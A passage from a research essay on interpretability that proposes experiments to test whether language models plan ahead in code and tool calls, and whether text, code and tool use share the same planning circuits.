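It would be better to keep the original probe and test it on positions where the label is about to change. A probe that relied on the current label would then have an AUC far below 0.5, while one that predicted the change would score above 0.5. A second test should hold the current label fixed by using only states where the code currently fails its tests. A new probe would have to predict which of these states are followed by a passing version within $k$ steps. Because they all have the same current label, a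 probe that read only that label would have an AUC of 0.5.

The horizon would be easier to interpret if it were counted backwards from an edit. The researcher could use states from 1, 5, 10 and 25 steps before the next edit to predict whether it will make the code pass. Comparing only attempts at the same task would remove the effect of task difficulty. This is possible because each task had ten attempts, and 203 of Laguna's 500 Verified tasks and 174 of Qwen3.6's had both successes and failures.

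To control for elapsed steps, the researcher could adapt a method from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). This method gives all states at the same position one random label and trains a second probe on these labels, which it can predict only from the position. Subtracting the second probe's AUC from the real probe's AUC shows how much of the real probe's performance comes from information other than position. Here, the researcher would assign the random labels by step number instead of position.

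The last baseline is a classifier that reads the whole transcript up to the same point, including the agent's reasoning. An agent may describe a fix several steps before making it, so a probe may detect that written plan rather than a hidden one. A stricter baseline would run Laguna's transcripts through Qwen3.6 and train the same kind of probe on Qwen3.6's states. If this probe predicted Laguna's next edit equally well, the signal would probably come from the transcript, although both models might have formed the same plan.

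### Steering what the code will do

If the signal survived these controls, a researcher could add the probe's direction to the hidden state several steps before an edit, let the agent continue without further steering, and run the tests on its next edit. More passing edits than random directions produce would be some evidence that the direction matters, whereas fewer passing edits would mean little, because almost any disturbance can break code. Even an increase might only show that steering made the agent more careful, for example if it ran more tests before editing.

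Correctness is also a poor target for a test of planning, because an agent normally has no reason to aim for incorrect code. A better test would use two behaviours that are equally reasonable. Suppose a function has to remove repeated items from a list `xs`. Given `[3, 1, 3]`, it could keep the first 3 and return `[3, 1]`, or keep the last and return `[1, 3]`. Each behaviour has several implementations:

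| Behaviour | Using a dictionary | Using a list comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | `[x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]` |
| Keep the last | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs[::-1]))[::-1]` | `[x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[i+1:]]` |

Each request would specify the behaviour through examples of inputs and outputs, with different lists each time. Using only requests that led to dictionary programs, the researcher would average the hidden states at the end of the requests for each behaviour, then subtract the "keep the first" average from the "keep the last" average. They would add the resulting vector to the hidden state at the end of a request for a list comprehension that keeps the first. If the model wrote `xs[i+1:]` instead of `xs[:i]`, the vector must have carried more than a plan to write `[::-1]`, which doesn't appear in the comprehension.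 Running the programs would show whether the behaviour had changed, even if the model changed it with code the researcher hadn't anticipated.

None of the studies compares its representations of program behaviour with the features or attention heads that plan words in text. The robot model could not have reused a text-planning mechanism, because its training data contained only grids and programs. If it does represent future states, it learned to do so without training on prose, as Leela did in chess. Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6 are better candidates for reuse, but a researcher would first have to find out whether they plan couplets or articles, and which components they use. The researcher would also have to find the components that turn a predicted behaviour into code, which a probe direction doesn't identify.

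## Testing whether text, code and tool calls share the mechanism

A researcher who found planning in prose, code and tool calls separately would still have to show that the same components produce it in all three. Researchers have compared the components behind pairs of tasks that involve no planning. Their methods would work here too, and their warnings about what an overlap can mean would also apply.

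### Two tasks that use most of the same attention heads

The best-known comparison is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). It examines how GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 384 attention heads, solves two tasks that look quite different. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and then "Robert gave a ring to", which it should complete with "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one.

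They traced both tasks with path patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another but lets only chosen later components receive it. In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer a group of mover heads away from "Robert", and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The colours task starts and ends with mostly the same heads, but in the middle a few others signal to the mover heads which object the question is about. The names circuit has 29 heads and the colours circuit has 28. They share 25, or 78% of the 32 heads in either circuit.

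Two tasks can use the same head for different purposes, so Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the heads. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its wrong answers were always other colours from the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads, and one that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but this is less surprising because the intervention itself marked which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence that the heads serve the same purpose in both tasks. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit.

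Other tasks had much less in common with these two. When the model completes a date range with a later year, it uses 18 components, of which only three belong to the names circuit and four to the colours circuit. When it names a country's capital, it uses 16 components, of which four belong to both circuits. All four are mover heads, so the capitals task shares little with the other two except the stage that copies out an answer.

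The overlap between the names and colours tasks also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of GPT-2 XL's heads from the names task still acted as mover heads in the colours task, but they were no longer among the most important. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so low overlap in a model the size of Gemma-3-27B would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

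### How much overlap to expect

Suppose a researcher finds $a$ important components for text and $b$ for code, out of $N$ candidates. If the two sets were unrelated, each text component would have a chance of $b/N$ of also being in the code set. The expected number in common is therefore

$$\frac{ab}{N}.$$

Two random sets of 30 components, drawn from 400 candidates, would share 2.25 components on average. For the names and colours circuits, the overlap expected by chance is 2.1, far below the 25 that Merullo and colleagues found.

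The formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be important, but important heads often cluster in the same layers. If both sets of 30 came from the same 100 heads, they would share nine by chance on average. For this reason, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads involved in sycophancy and lying, also uses a test that accounts for the heads' layers.

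Studies also differ in how they measure overlap. A common choice is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 30 with 15 in common have an index of 0.33, although each shares half its members with the other.

Even an overlap far above chance may be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks, including addition, the names task and school science questions, in five small models. They first built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of choosing components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for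 all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

Circuits built from individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But these circuits varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Circuits also depend heavily on the method used to choose components. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while those found by one method on two different tasks averaged 0.56. A comparison between text and code should therefore use the same method for both.

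Given Li and Subramani's results, a researcher should also compare the text and code circuits with the circuit for an unrelated task, such as answering science questions. If the text and code circuits overlap no more with each other than with that circuit, their overlap is not evidence of shared planning. Comparing the circuits for two wordings of the same text task would give a realistic maximum for the overlap. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two ways of prompting a model for the same task shared an average of 73% of one type of attention head, so a researcher shouldn't expect 100% between text and code.

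### Tasks that share only their answer stage

In October 2026, Li, Khargonekar and Shen described a problem that directly affects the planned comparison (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*). They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long sequences containing different numbers of the letters B and C, and looked for attention heads through which these numbers affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then disabled eight of these heads while the model did a task in ordinary English. It read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to judge whether one state had more support than the other.

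Accuracy on the English task fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the English task itself. So some of the heads matter for both tasks. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the shared heads weigh evidence or only help to write the answer.

Another of their experiments suggests that the heads' influence depends at least partly on which words the model is choosing between. They chose a set of heads while the model was deciding between "various" and "successful", then changed the answer words but kept the same heads. Disabling those heads removed 77% of the effect of the letter counts on a choice between "yes" and "no", but only 38% of the effect on a choice between "cat" and "dog".

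### The same arithmetic in digits, words and Python

Arithmetic is the closest existing comparison across formats because the same problem can be written in different ways. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

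For each format, the researchers selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers. The Jaccard index between the digit neurons and the English ones averaged 0.145, compared with about 0.005 for random sets, so about a quarter of each set was common to both. The indices for Spanish and Italian were 0.078 and 0.069. Models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model made little use of its digit neurons on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong.

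De Varda and colleagues warn that a model may use the same neurons without following the same procedure. Their results also suggest that researchers comparing text with code should use only formats in which the model succeeds, because frequent failures in one format could explain low overlap.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the important late-layer neurons separately for each format. Disabling the neurons common to all three formats quickly damaged performance in every format, while disabling random neurons had little effect.

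Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activations of about 50 common neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the formats share a circuit and that failures happen when it is in the wrong state.

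However, they copied the neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the answer. Many of these neurons seem to represent the answer itself. For addition written in symbols, about four in five of the labels they gave the shared neurons describe the result, such as its range or digits, and the rest describe the numbers being added. Copying the neurons may therefore have inserted the right answer into an output stage that the formats share, even if their earlier steps differ. Naganna and colleagues also left open whether the same attention heads bring the numbers to the last token in each format.

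A model probably uses some of the same features for "1" in text and code. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that prose, arithmetic and code with similar meanings produce similar hidden states in a model's intermediate layers. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists a study in which English and programming languages shared neurons. It is harder to tell whether the model uses its features for "1" to choose earlier words in the same way in both.

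### One verb in three formats

The proposed experiment below extends Hanna and Ameisen's task of choosing "is" or "are" before a number. In each format, the model has to choose the verb before the number appears, but it writes the number only in the text format.

| Format | What the model reads | What it should write | Where the 1 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there` | `is 1` | The model writes it |
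| Code | `left = 5 - 4`, then `print("Now there` | `is", left)` | The program prints it |
| Tool call | A note that 5 dogs came and 4 went, then `Now there` | `is`, then a call to `calculate(5 - 4)` | The harness inserts it |

In the tool format, the prompt should explain that the harness will insert the calculator's output directly into the sentence and that the answer ends there. Otherwise, a feature for "1" could be active because the model is preparing to repeat the number.

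Programmers usually write messages that suit any value, such as `"Dogs left:"`. The code prompt should therefore say that the program will run once and that its output must be grammatical, and it should include solved examples with both verbs. It should not include a comment about dogs arriving and leaving, because the model could then solve the text version inside the code.

This experiment tests only backward planning. If a researcher suppresses the model's representation of 1, the verb may change, but the calculator will still return 1 unless the model also changes the call. A positive result would show that an expected tool result shapes the words before the call. The dial experiment tests whether the expected result also shapes the call.

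Qwen3-8B is a good model to start with because it always chose "is" correctly in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment and transcoders are available for it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, nearly always kept the right number, while the 14B and 32B models often changed it to match the verb, writing "1" after a mistaken "is". A researcher can therefore disrupt Qwen3-8B's choice of verb and still check whether it can subtract.

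### Confirming that the verb follows the number

Before looking inside the model, the researcher has to confirm that it uses the number to choose the verb in all three formats. Counting correct answers could mislead. If "is" is simply the commoner word after "there" in code, the model will look accurate whenever the answer is 1. A better measure starts from the log odds of the two verbs for a prompt $x$,

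$$m(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{is} \mid x)}{P(\text{are} \mid x)},$$

and compares prompts whose answer is 1 with prompts whose answer is 2. For format $f$, the contrast is

$$D_f = \overline{m}_f(1) - \overline{m}_f(2),$$

where each term is an average over prompts. A general preference for "is" raises both averages equally and leaves $D_f$ unchanged. If $D_f$ is close to zero, the verb does not depend on the number, and the format is unusable with that model.

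The original dataset is unbalanced, with only 80 of its 360 prompts requiring "is". The prompts combine each of ten animals with every subtraction of two different numbers from 1 to 9 that has a positive answer. The new dataset should contain equal numbers of each answer and avoid prompts in which the answer already appears as a digit. The five subtractions from 5 − 4 to 9 − 8, which equal 1, and the five from 5 − 3 to 9 − 7, which equal 2, meet both conditions and start with the same numbers.

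The researcher should also add neutral words or lines so that the prompts have the same number of tokens and the numbers are equally far from the verb. Otherwise a difference between text and code might reflect only distance, because attention heads can behave differently over longer distances.

### Finding and changing the features for "1"

The next step is to find features for "1" that are active at the word "there", just before the verb. For each format separately, the researcher would apply Hanna and Ameisen's rule for picking planning features to half of the prompts and keep the other half for the interventions.

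The selected sets will probably overlap by much more than $ab/N$, because the rule picks only features related to "1" and a model has few of those. This overlap would therefore say little about planning. A stronger test is to set the features found in text to zero in all three formats, and then do the same with those found in code and in tool calls. If $D_f^{(s)}$ is the contrast that remains in format $f$ after the researcher ablates the features found in format $s$, the share of the contrast removed is

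$$R_{s \to f} = 1 - \frac{D_f^{(s)}}{D_f}.$$

This gives nine results. If the formats use the same representation, the features found in text should remove about as much of the contrast in code as the features found in code do. If each format uses its own representation, only the three results where the features are tested in the format they were found in should be large.

Boosting should have the opposite effect, so multiplying the "1" features by five should make "is" more likely when the model wrongly prefers "are" before a 1. Both interventions need a control that changes the same number of random features active at the same token. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, this control had little effect on "is" and "are".

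In the original experiments, the planning features mattered only for the less common verb, "is". If "is" turns out to be the default in code, the model may need a plan only to write "are". Features for "1" may then have no effect in code, even if the model plans, so the researcher should repeat the search with features for "2".

### Patching the number from one format into another

Ablation shows whether the formats depend on the same features. Patching can show whether a number represented in one format works in another. Copying the whole hidden state from text into code would be a poor test, because the state also contains information about the format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that vectors that make a model perform a task cluster more by prompt format than by concept. The copied state might therefore change the verb in the code simply by making the model continue in prose.

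A method from Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, largely avoids this by adding only the difference between two states from the same format. For the verb experiment, the researcher could take the difference between 8 − 7 and 8 − 6 in text and add it to the state for 5 − 3 in code:

$$h_{\text{code}}(5-3) \;\rightarrow\; h_{\text{code}}(5-3) + \big[h_{\text{text}}(8-7) - h_{\text{text}}(8-6)\big].$$

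Most of what the two text states share cancels out. The remainder should include the difference between 1 and 2, so the verb in the code should change from "are" to "is". The code prompt uses different numbers from the text prompts, so a copied digit is less likely to produce the right result by accident.

Shan's controls also suit this experiment. Besides the random and unchanged patches suggested for the dial, Shan used a difference of the same length that represents the wrong change. Here that would be the difference between 3 and 2, which should leave "are" in place because both numbers are plural. Only one of 36 planned transfers passed all the tests in Qwen2.5-7B, so some pairs of formats may not work, even with closely related tasks.

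The difference between 1 and 2 at the word "there" may also include the difference between "is" and "are", because the model is about to write the verb. To test whether a patch from code or tool calls into text carries the number as well as the verb, the researcher can supply "are" and let the model write the number. If a text prompt that would have continued with "2" now continues with "1", the patch carried the number. If it still continues with "2", the result is less informative, because the model can repeat the subtraction after reading the verb. In Maar and colleagues' experiment, steering often changed the verb without changing the number.

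The researcher should also patch at the end of the sentence or line that contains the subtraction. The state there can contain the result but is less likely to contain the verb, which comes several tokens later. If that patch changes the verb, the model must have computed the number early and used it later. Many models may do the subtraction only when the result is used, as Merin's results suggest, in which case this patch will have no effect in any format.

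### Following the number to the verb

A positive result on the tests so far would show only a shared representation. Testing for a shared mechanism requires finding the components that turn "1" into "is" and checking whether they are the same across text, code and tool calls.

This can begin with a prompt whose answer is 2. The researcher switches on the "1" features at their usual strength and records how much the log odds of "is" increase. Call this increase $E$. The researcher then repeats the intervention while holding one later feature or attention head $c$ at its original value, which gives a smaller increase $E_c$ if the effect normally passes through $c$. The share that depends on $c$ is

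$$1 - \frac{E_c}{E}.$$

The components with the largest shares are the link between the number and the verb. Hanna and Ameisen's control with frozen features suggests that such a link exists. However, more of the effect remained after freezing in the "is" and "are" task than in the "a" and "an" task, so some "1" features may promote "is" directly.

The strongest test is to disable the link found in text while the model writes code or a tool call. Setting the link's components to zero could harm the model's performance in general, so the researcher should set each one to its average over prompts with the answers 1 and 2 in the same format. This removes information about the number but keeps the component's usual output. If the formats share the mechanism, the contrast $D_f$ should fall sharply in code and tool calls too. Disabling random components from the same layers should have much less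 effect.

A positive result could be too easy to get, because fixed weights connect two features at the same token through the residual stream. If text and code use the same feature for "1" and the same feature to promote "is", the direct connection between those features exists in both formats, and only its importance relative to other inputs can vary. A shared mechanism would be a more informative finding if the model stored the number at the end of the earlier line. Attention heads would then have to retrieve it, and a model could easily use different heads for prose and code.

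### Separating planning from subtraction and grammar

Disabling the link might instead damage the subtraction. In text, the researcher can check by supplying the verb and seeing whether the model still writes the right number. In code, the researcher can complete the program with either verb and ask the model what it will print. For the tool call, the researcher can ask the same question after the note about the dogs, without giving the model a calculator. If the model still gives the right numbers, the damage is limited to the choice of verb.

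The other danger is that the formats share only the stage that writes "is" or "are", as in Li and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks. Some sharing at this stage is likely, because models use similar machinery for verb agreement in different languages. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found a direction for grammatical number in the first-generation Gemma 2B's internal states on English text and used it to switch Spanish verbs between singular and plural. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) mapped where patching affects agreement in different languages and found average correlations of about 0.60 to 0.69 between the languages' maps.

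A sentence opening such as "The dog beside the cats" can separate this output stage from planning. The model should continue with "is", but it has already read the subject and doesn't need to anticipate a number. If disabling the text link does as much damage here as in the dog-counting task, the link contains components that handle grammar in general. The researcher should then exclude the components that this sentence also depends on from the link and repeat the test with the rest. If none of the remaining components affect code or tool calls, the formats share components for grammar but not for planning.

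Another check is to change the answer words. The prompts could end with "After that there", so the model has to choose between "was" and "were". Components that carry the number to the verb should still matter, while those that only promote the word "is" should not.

The following table applies separately to text and code and to text and tool calls, because text might share its mechanism with only one of them. The middle columns describe what happens in code or tool calls when the researcher intervenes on features or components found in text. Each conclusion assumes that the model chooses the verb correctly in both formats, that its subtraction survives and that random interventions have little effect.

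| Conclusion | Effect of the text features for "1" | Effect of disabling the text link | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | None | The second format's own features and link do affect its verb |
| Shared representation only | The verb changes as expected | None | The second format has its own link, and disabling that one separates the verb from the number |
| Shared mechanism | The verb changes as expected | The verb no longer follows the number | The effect remains with "was" and "were", and after removing components that ordinary agreement also needs |
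| Shared output stage only | None | The model chooses verbs less accurately | Ordinary agreement suffers equally, and the effect disappears after removing the components it needs |

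## Testing whether the mechanism was learned on text first

If the dog-counting experiment found that the components fitting a verb to a planned number in prose do the same job before a tool call, we would know that the mechanism is shared but not where it came from. The model could have learned it on prose and then applied it to tools. It could also have learned it on code, where an early line often has to suit a later one, or on prose and code together. Or tool training could have built the mechanism, and prose could have come to depend on it afterwards. The finished model might look the same in all of these cases.

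### Why "text first" is hard to isolate

"Text" here has to mean ordinary prose, without code, logs or terminal sessions, because programs and tool transcripts are text too. Pretraining data usually include code from the beginning, so a model may never go through a stage where it has learned to plan sentences but has not yet seen a program.

Models also pick up some knowledge of how programs run before they are specifically trained on it. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a Python function and the current values of its variables, and asked for the state after the next line. Without training on execution traces, which are records of these line-by-line states, the model identified the correct next line 53.8% of the time and the whole state 10.6% of the time. It could have learned this from code, from tutorials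 that explain code in prose, or from printed output.

The model got the variables' values right only 26.9% of the time, which Armengol-Estapé and colleagues take as a hint that general training data lack execution traces. But related material is public. *Qwen-AgentWorld* drew part of its training data from public recordings of terminal sessions and logs of tool calls, and other developers have probably collected some of the same material unintentionally.

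Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning doesn't show whether it learned the mechanism on text first. Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning in code in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but that version had already trained on a lot of code.

### Teacher forcing and learning from one's own outputs

In pretraining, and in fine-tuning on example transcripts, the model predicts each token after reading the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that it can keep a model from learning to plan. In their test task, several separate paths lead out from a start node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. If $p$ describes the graph and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the nodes on the correct path, teacher forcing maximises

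$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Only $r_1$ requires the model to look ahead. After that, each node has a single successor, which the model can find in the list of edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal. It then has to learn to predict $r_1$ from a training signal that doesn't reward a partly correct method.

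With $d$ paths to choose from, the models picked the right one about $1/d$ of the time, no better than chance, even after fitting 200,000 training graphs perfectly. Given a wrong first node, they nearly always followed that path to its end. Even models trained from scratch learned to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, which requires no lookahead. The networks could therefore carry out the steps of a solution, but teacher forcing did not lead them to work through those steps before choosing the first node.

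Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier nodes during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that the method did not work consistently.

Teacher forcing does not always have this effect. In the sine task described earlier, the correct earlier outputs didn't reveal the later ones, and Wu, Morris and Levine's normally trained transformer learned to compute values well before it needed them.

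Teacher forcing also prevents the model from seeing the consequences of its own tool calls. Suppose the model would have written `cat server.log`, but the example transcript contains `tail -n 20 server.log`. Under teacher forcing, the model reads twenty lines of output and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it runs its own command, receives thousands of lines and may fail the task. This risk of failure is the extra pressure to plan that Hanna and Ameisen expect from reinforcement learning, though they didn't test for it.

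More training on tool use does not necessarily make a model better at predicting results. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on terminal tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate on 100 held-out tasks rose from 34.2% to 54.9%, but its ability to predict terminal output barely changed. The model may still have learned to form rough expectations, such as whether a listing will be long, that would hardly affect a score averaged over every token of output.

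Shrivastava and colleagues then added a small loss for predicting the output of the model's own commands. Prediction improved sharply, and so did performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 445 attempts, Qwen3-8B's successes rose from 12 to 23, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 23 to 48. A third model, which had already learned from expert transcripts, went only from 34 to 35.

### Models trained to predict what code and tools will do

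*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. During mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learned from execution traces of over 120 million Python functions and from 3 million runs of a coding agent. The loss covered the agent's actions and about half of the environment's responses. The final model predicts the output of short Python functions with 94.3% accuracy on the CruxEval benchmark. It also fixes 65.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when it can generate several candidate fixes.

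Given only a description or some tests, Code World Model can write the execution trace of a function that does not exist yet, then assemble the function from the lines in the trace. This is a form of planning from behaviour to code, but the plan is in the visible output. Much of the benefit of trace training comes from writing the steps down. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on CruxEval-style output prediction, it scored 49.3% on CruxEval when it gave outputs directly and 79.7% when it also wrote a trace of the variables that changed.

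In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (April 2026), Maimon, Yoran and colleagues added execution traces, rewritten as ordinary explanations, to the fine-tuning data. This raised CruxEval scores from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also trained Code World Model to write a solution to a programming problem, predict its output on the public tests, and revise it if the predicted output didn't match the expected output. It solved 63.2% of one set of competition problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write solutions and 65.3% with real execution.

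Without the training, the procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's solve rate on the same problems by 10.6 percentage points. Maimon and colleagues observed that models without this training predicted outputs poorly and ignored the feedback. In this method, the model predicts the output after writing the code, so the prediction can guide a repair but can't have shaped the first draft.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) applied the same idea to tools, using more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. In one experiment, a 35-billion-parameter model was trained to predict the environment's next response, without calling any tools. It then improved on all seven agent benchmarks, for instance from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When it predicted the next result in its written reasoning, it was right 78.3% of the time,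 up from 69.9%.

One task required the model to configure a mail server. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the routing alone would work, and it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that this would fail because the server checks recipients first, so it changed the list of recipients. The prediction clearly shaped the action here, but the model had written the prediction in its reasoning. The experiment also has no comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on another task, so general practice in reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

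#### Foresight that helps only when later training uses it

Also in June 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, made a more closely matched comparison. Two copies of a model with 2 billion parameters went through mid-training on the same agent transcripts. In one copy's data, some steps also had a summary of what would happen next and an estimate of the chance of success. The researchers then gave both copies the same kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These are their average scores on seven question-answering datasets that require search:

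| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Ordinary mid-training | Mid-training with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| No written foresight | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Predicted future only | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Predicted future and chance of success | 47.0 | 49.1 |

Rewarding accurate foresight during reinforcement learning raised the best score to 50.6. *Internalizing the Future* argues that fine-tuning alone teaches a model to imitate the format of foresight without making good predictions. In the first row, which is more relevant to transfer, mid-training with foresight gave no benefit when later training didn't require predictions, so a model may have a useful skill that it doesn't use on a new task.

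Training a model to predict output before training it to act may also fail to help. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on terminal sessions and then trained them with GRPO. One Qwen3-4B model learned to predict commands and terminal output together, another learned only commands, and a third learned output first and then commands. After GRPO, they succeeded on 7.2%, 5.6% and 5.3% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0. On unfamiliar code-editing tasks, the figures were 13.9%, 9.7% and 10.0%. Training on commands alone makes a model worse at predicting output, so the third model may have lost much of what it had learned about output when it was trained on commands. With Qwen3-8B, joint training did worse than training on commands alone when the model had one attempt per terminal task, but better when it had sixteen.

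### Following the text mechanism through checkpoints

We can't tell from these improvements which circuits produced them. Training a model to predict terminal output may add to its knowledge of terminals, make its reasoning more careful, or increase its use of a planning circuit it already had. A researcher would have to look inside the model at several points in its training to distinguish these explanations.

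Meta released checkpoints of Code World Model, which are copies of its weights saved after mid-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Even the earliest was trained on execution traces, so these checkpoints could show whether reinforcement learning changes an existing mechanism, but not whether the model first learned that mechanism from prose. The Pythia models have checkpoints from throughout pretraining, but their training data included code throughout.

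A practical alternative would be to teach an existing model a newly invented tool. Qwen3-14B would suit this because it already chooses "is" or "are" to match a number it hasn't written yet. The proposed tool, `count(mode, a, b)`, returns $a-b$. The mode has to be `one` if the result will be 1 and `many` if it will be larger, or the tool returns an error. The model has to choose the mode before the tool runs, and it has to learn the rule from examples because the prompt doesn't explain it.

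Before tool training, the researcher would find the prose link, the components that carry the number to the verb in sentences such as "Now there is 1". At each checkpoint $t$ during tool training, the researcher would measure how much the log odds of `one` over `many` differ between problems whose answer is 1 and problems whose answer is 2, the same kind of contrast as in the dog-counting experiment. $R(t)$ is the share of this contrast that disabling the prose link would remove.

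If the model reuses the prose link, $R(t)$ should be high from the first checkpoint at which the mode follows the result. Tool training might damage or move the original mechanism, so the researcher should also measure at each checkpoint how much the verb in prose depends on the link.

Attention heads are easier to track across checkpoints than features. A head keeps its place in the network, although its function may change. Features come from a transcoder, and one trained on the original Qwen3-14B may fit a later checkpoint poorly. Training one transcoder on states from all the checkpoints would make its features easier to compare between them.

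A high $R(t)$ would show that tool calls use a mechanism that existed before tool training, but Qwen3-14B has also learned from code and might have developed the mechanism there. The researcher should therefore find the corresponding link in code and disable the parts that the prose and code links don't share. If tool calls depended only on the parts specific to prose, that would suggest the mechanism came from prose. If they depended only on the shared parts, its origin would remain unknown.

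### Disabling the text mechanism while the model learns

Saved checkpoints show which components a model uses at each stage, but this evidence is correlational and can't establish whether the model needed the old mechanism to learn the new task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a way to test this causally, by holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training and observing how the circuit develops. The circuit in that study involves induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

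A researcher could do the same with `count`. They would hold the prose link at its average output throughout tool training in one copy of the model, and hold the same number of random components from the same layers fixed in another. Slower learning in the first copy would be ambiguous, because the prose link may also help with things other than planning. So both copies should also learn a control tool, whose mode depends on whether the first number is greater than 5. The model has already read that number, so it doesn't have to anticipate anything.

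Let $S$ be the number of training steps a copy needs to reach a chosen accuracy on `count`, and $S'$ the number it needs on the control tool. The slowdown specific to planning is

$$\frac{S_{\text{link}} / S_{\text{random}}}{S'_{\text{link}} / S'_{\text{random}}}.$$

A value well above 1 would mean that the prose link helps the model learn to choose a call by its expected result. A value near 1 would mean that the model can learn this equally well without the link. The model might still use the link when available, so the checkpoint test would remain necessary.

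The words `one` and `many` are close in meaning to singular and plural, so the tool call might share only a grammatical concept with prose. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary modes, such as `red` and `blue`, would help rule this out.

### Small models trained on two kinds of prose

Only a model trained from scratch can have a first stage that really contains no code. The second proposed test would train small models on one of two sets of simple stories:

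- **Planning prose:** "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1."
- **Control prose:** "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now 1 is there."

The planning and control stories contain the same words and require the same subtraction. In planning prose, the model has to use the answer to choose a verb that comes before it, whereas in control prose the verb comes after the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly removed the need for lookahead by reversing the path. Both groups of models would then learn `count` and the control tool from the same examples, with the same model size and number of training steps. Each model should start from the same random weights as a partner in the other group, and the experiment should include many such pairs.

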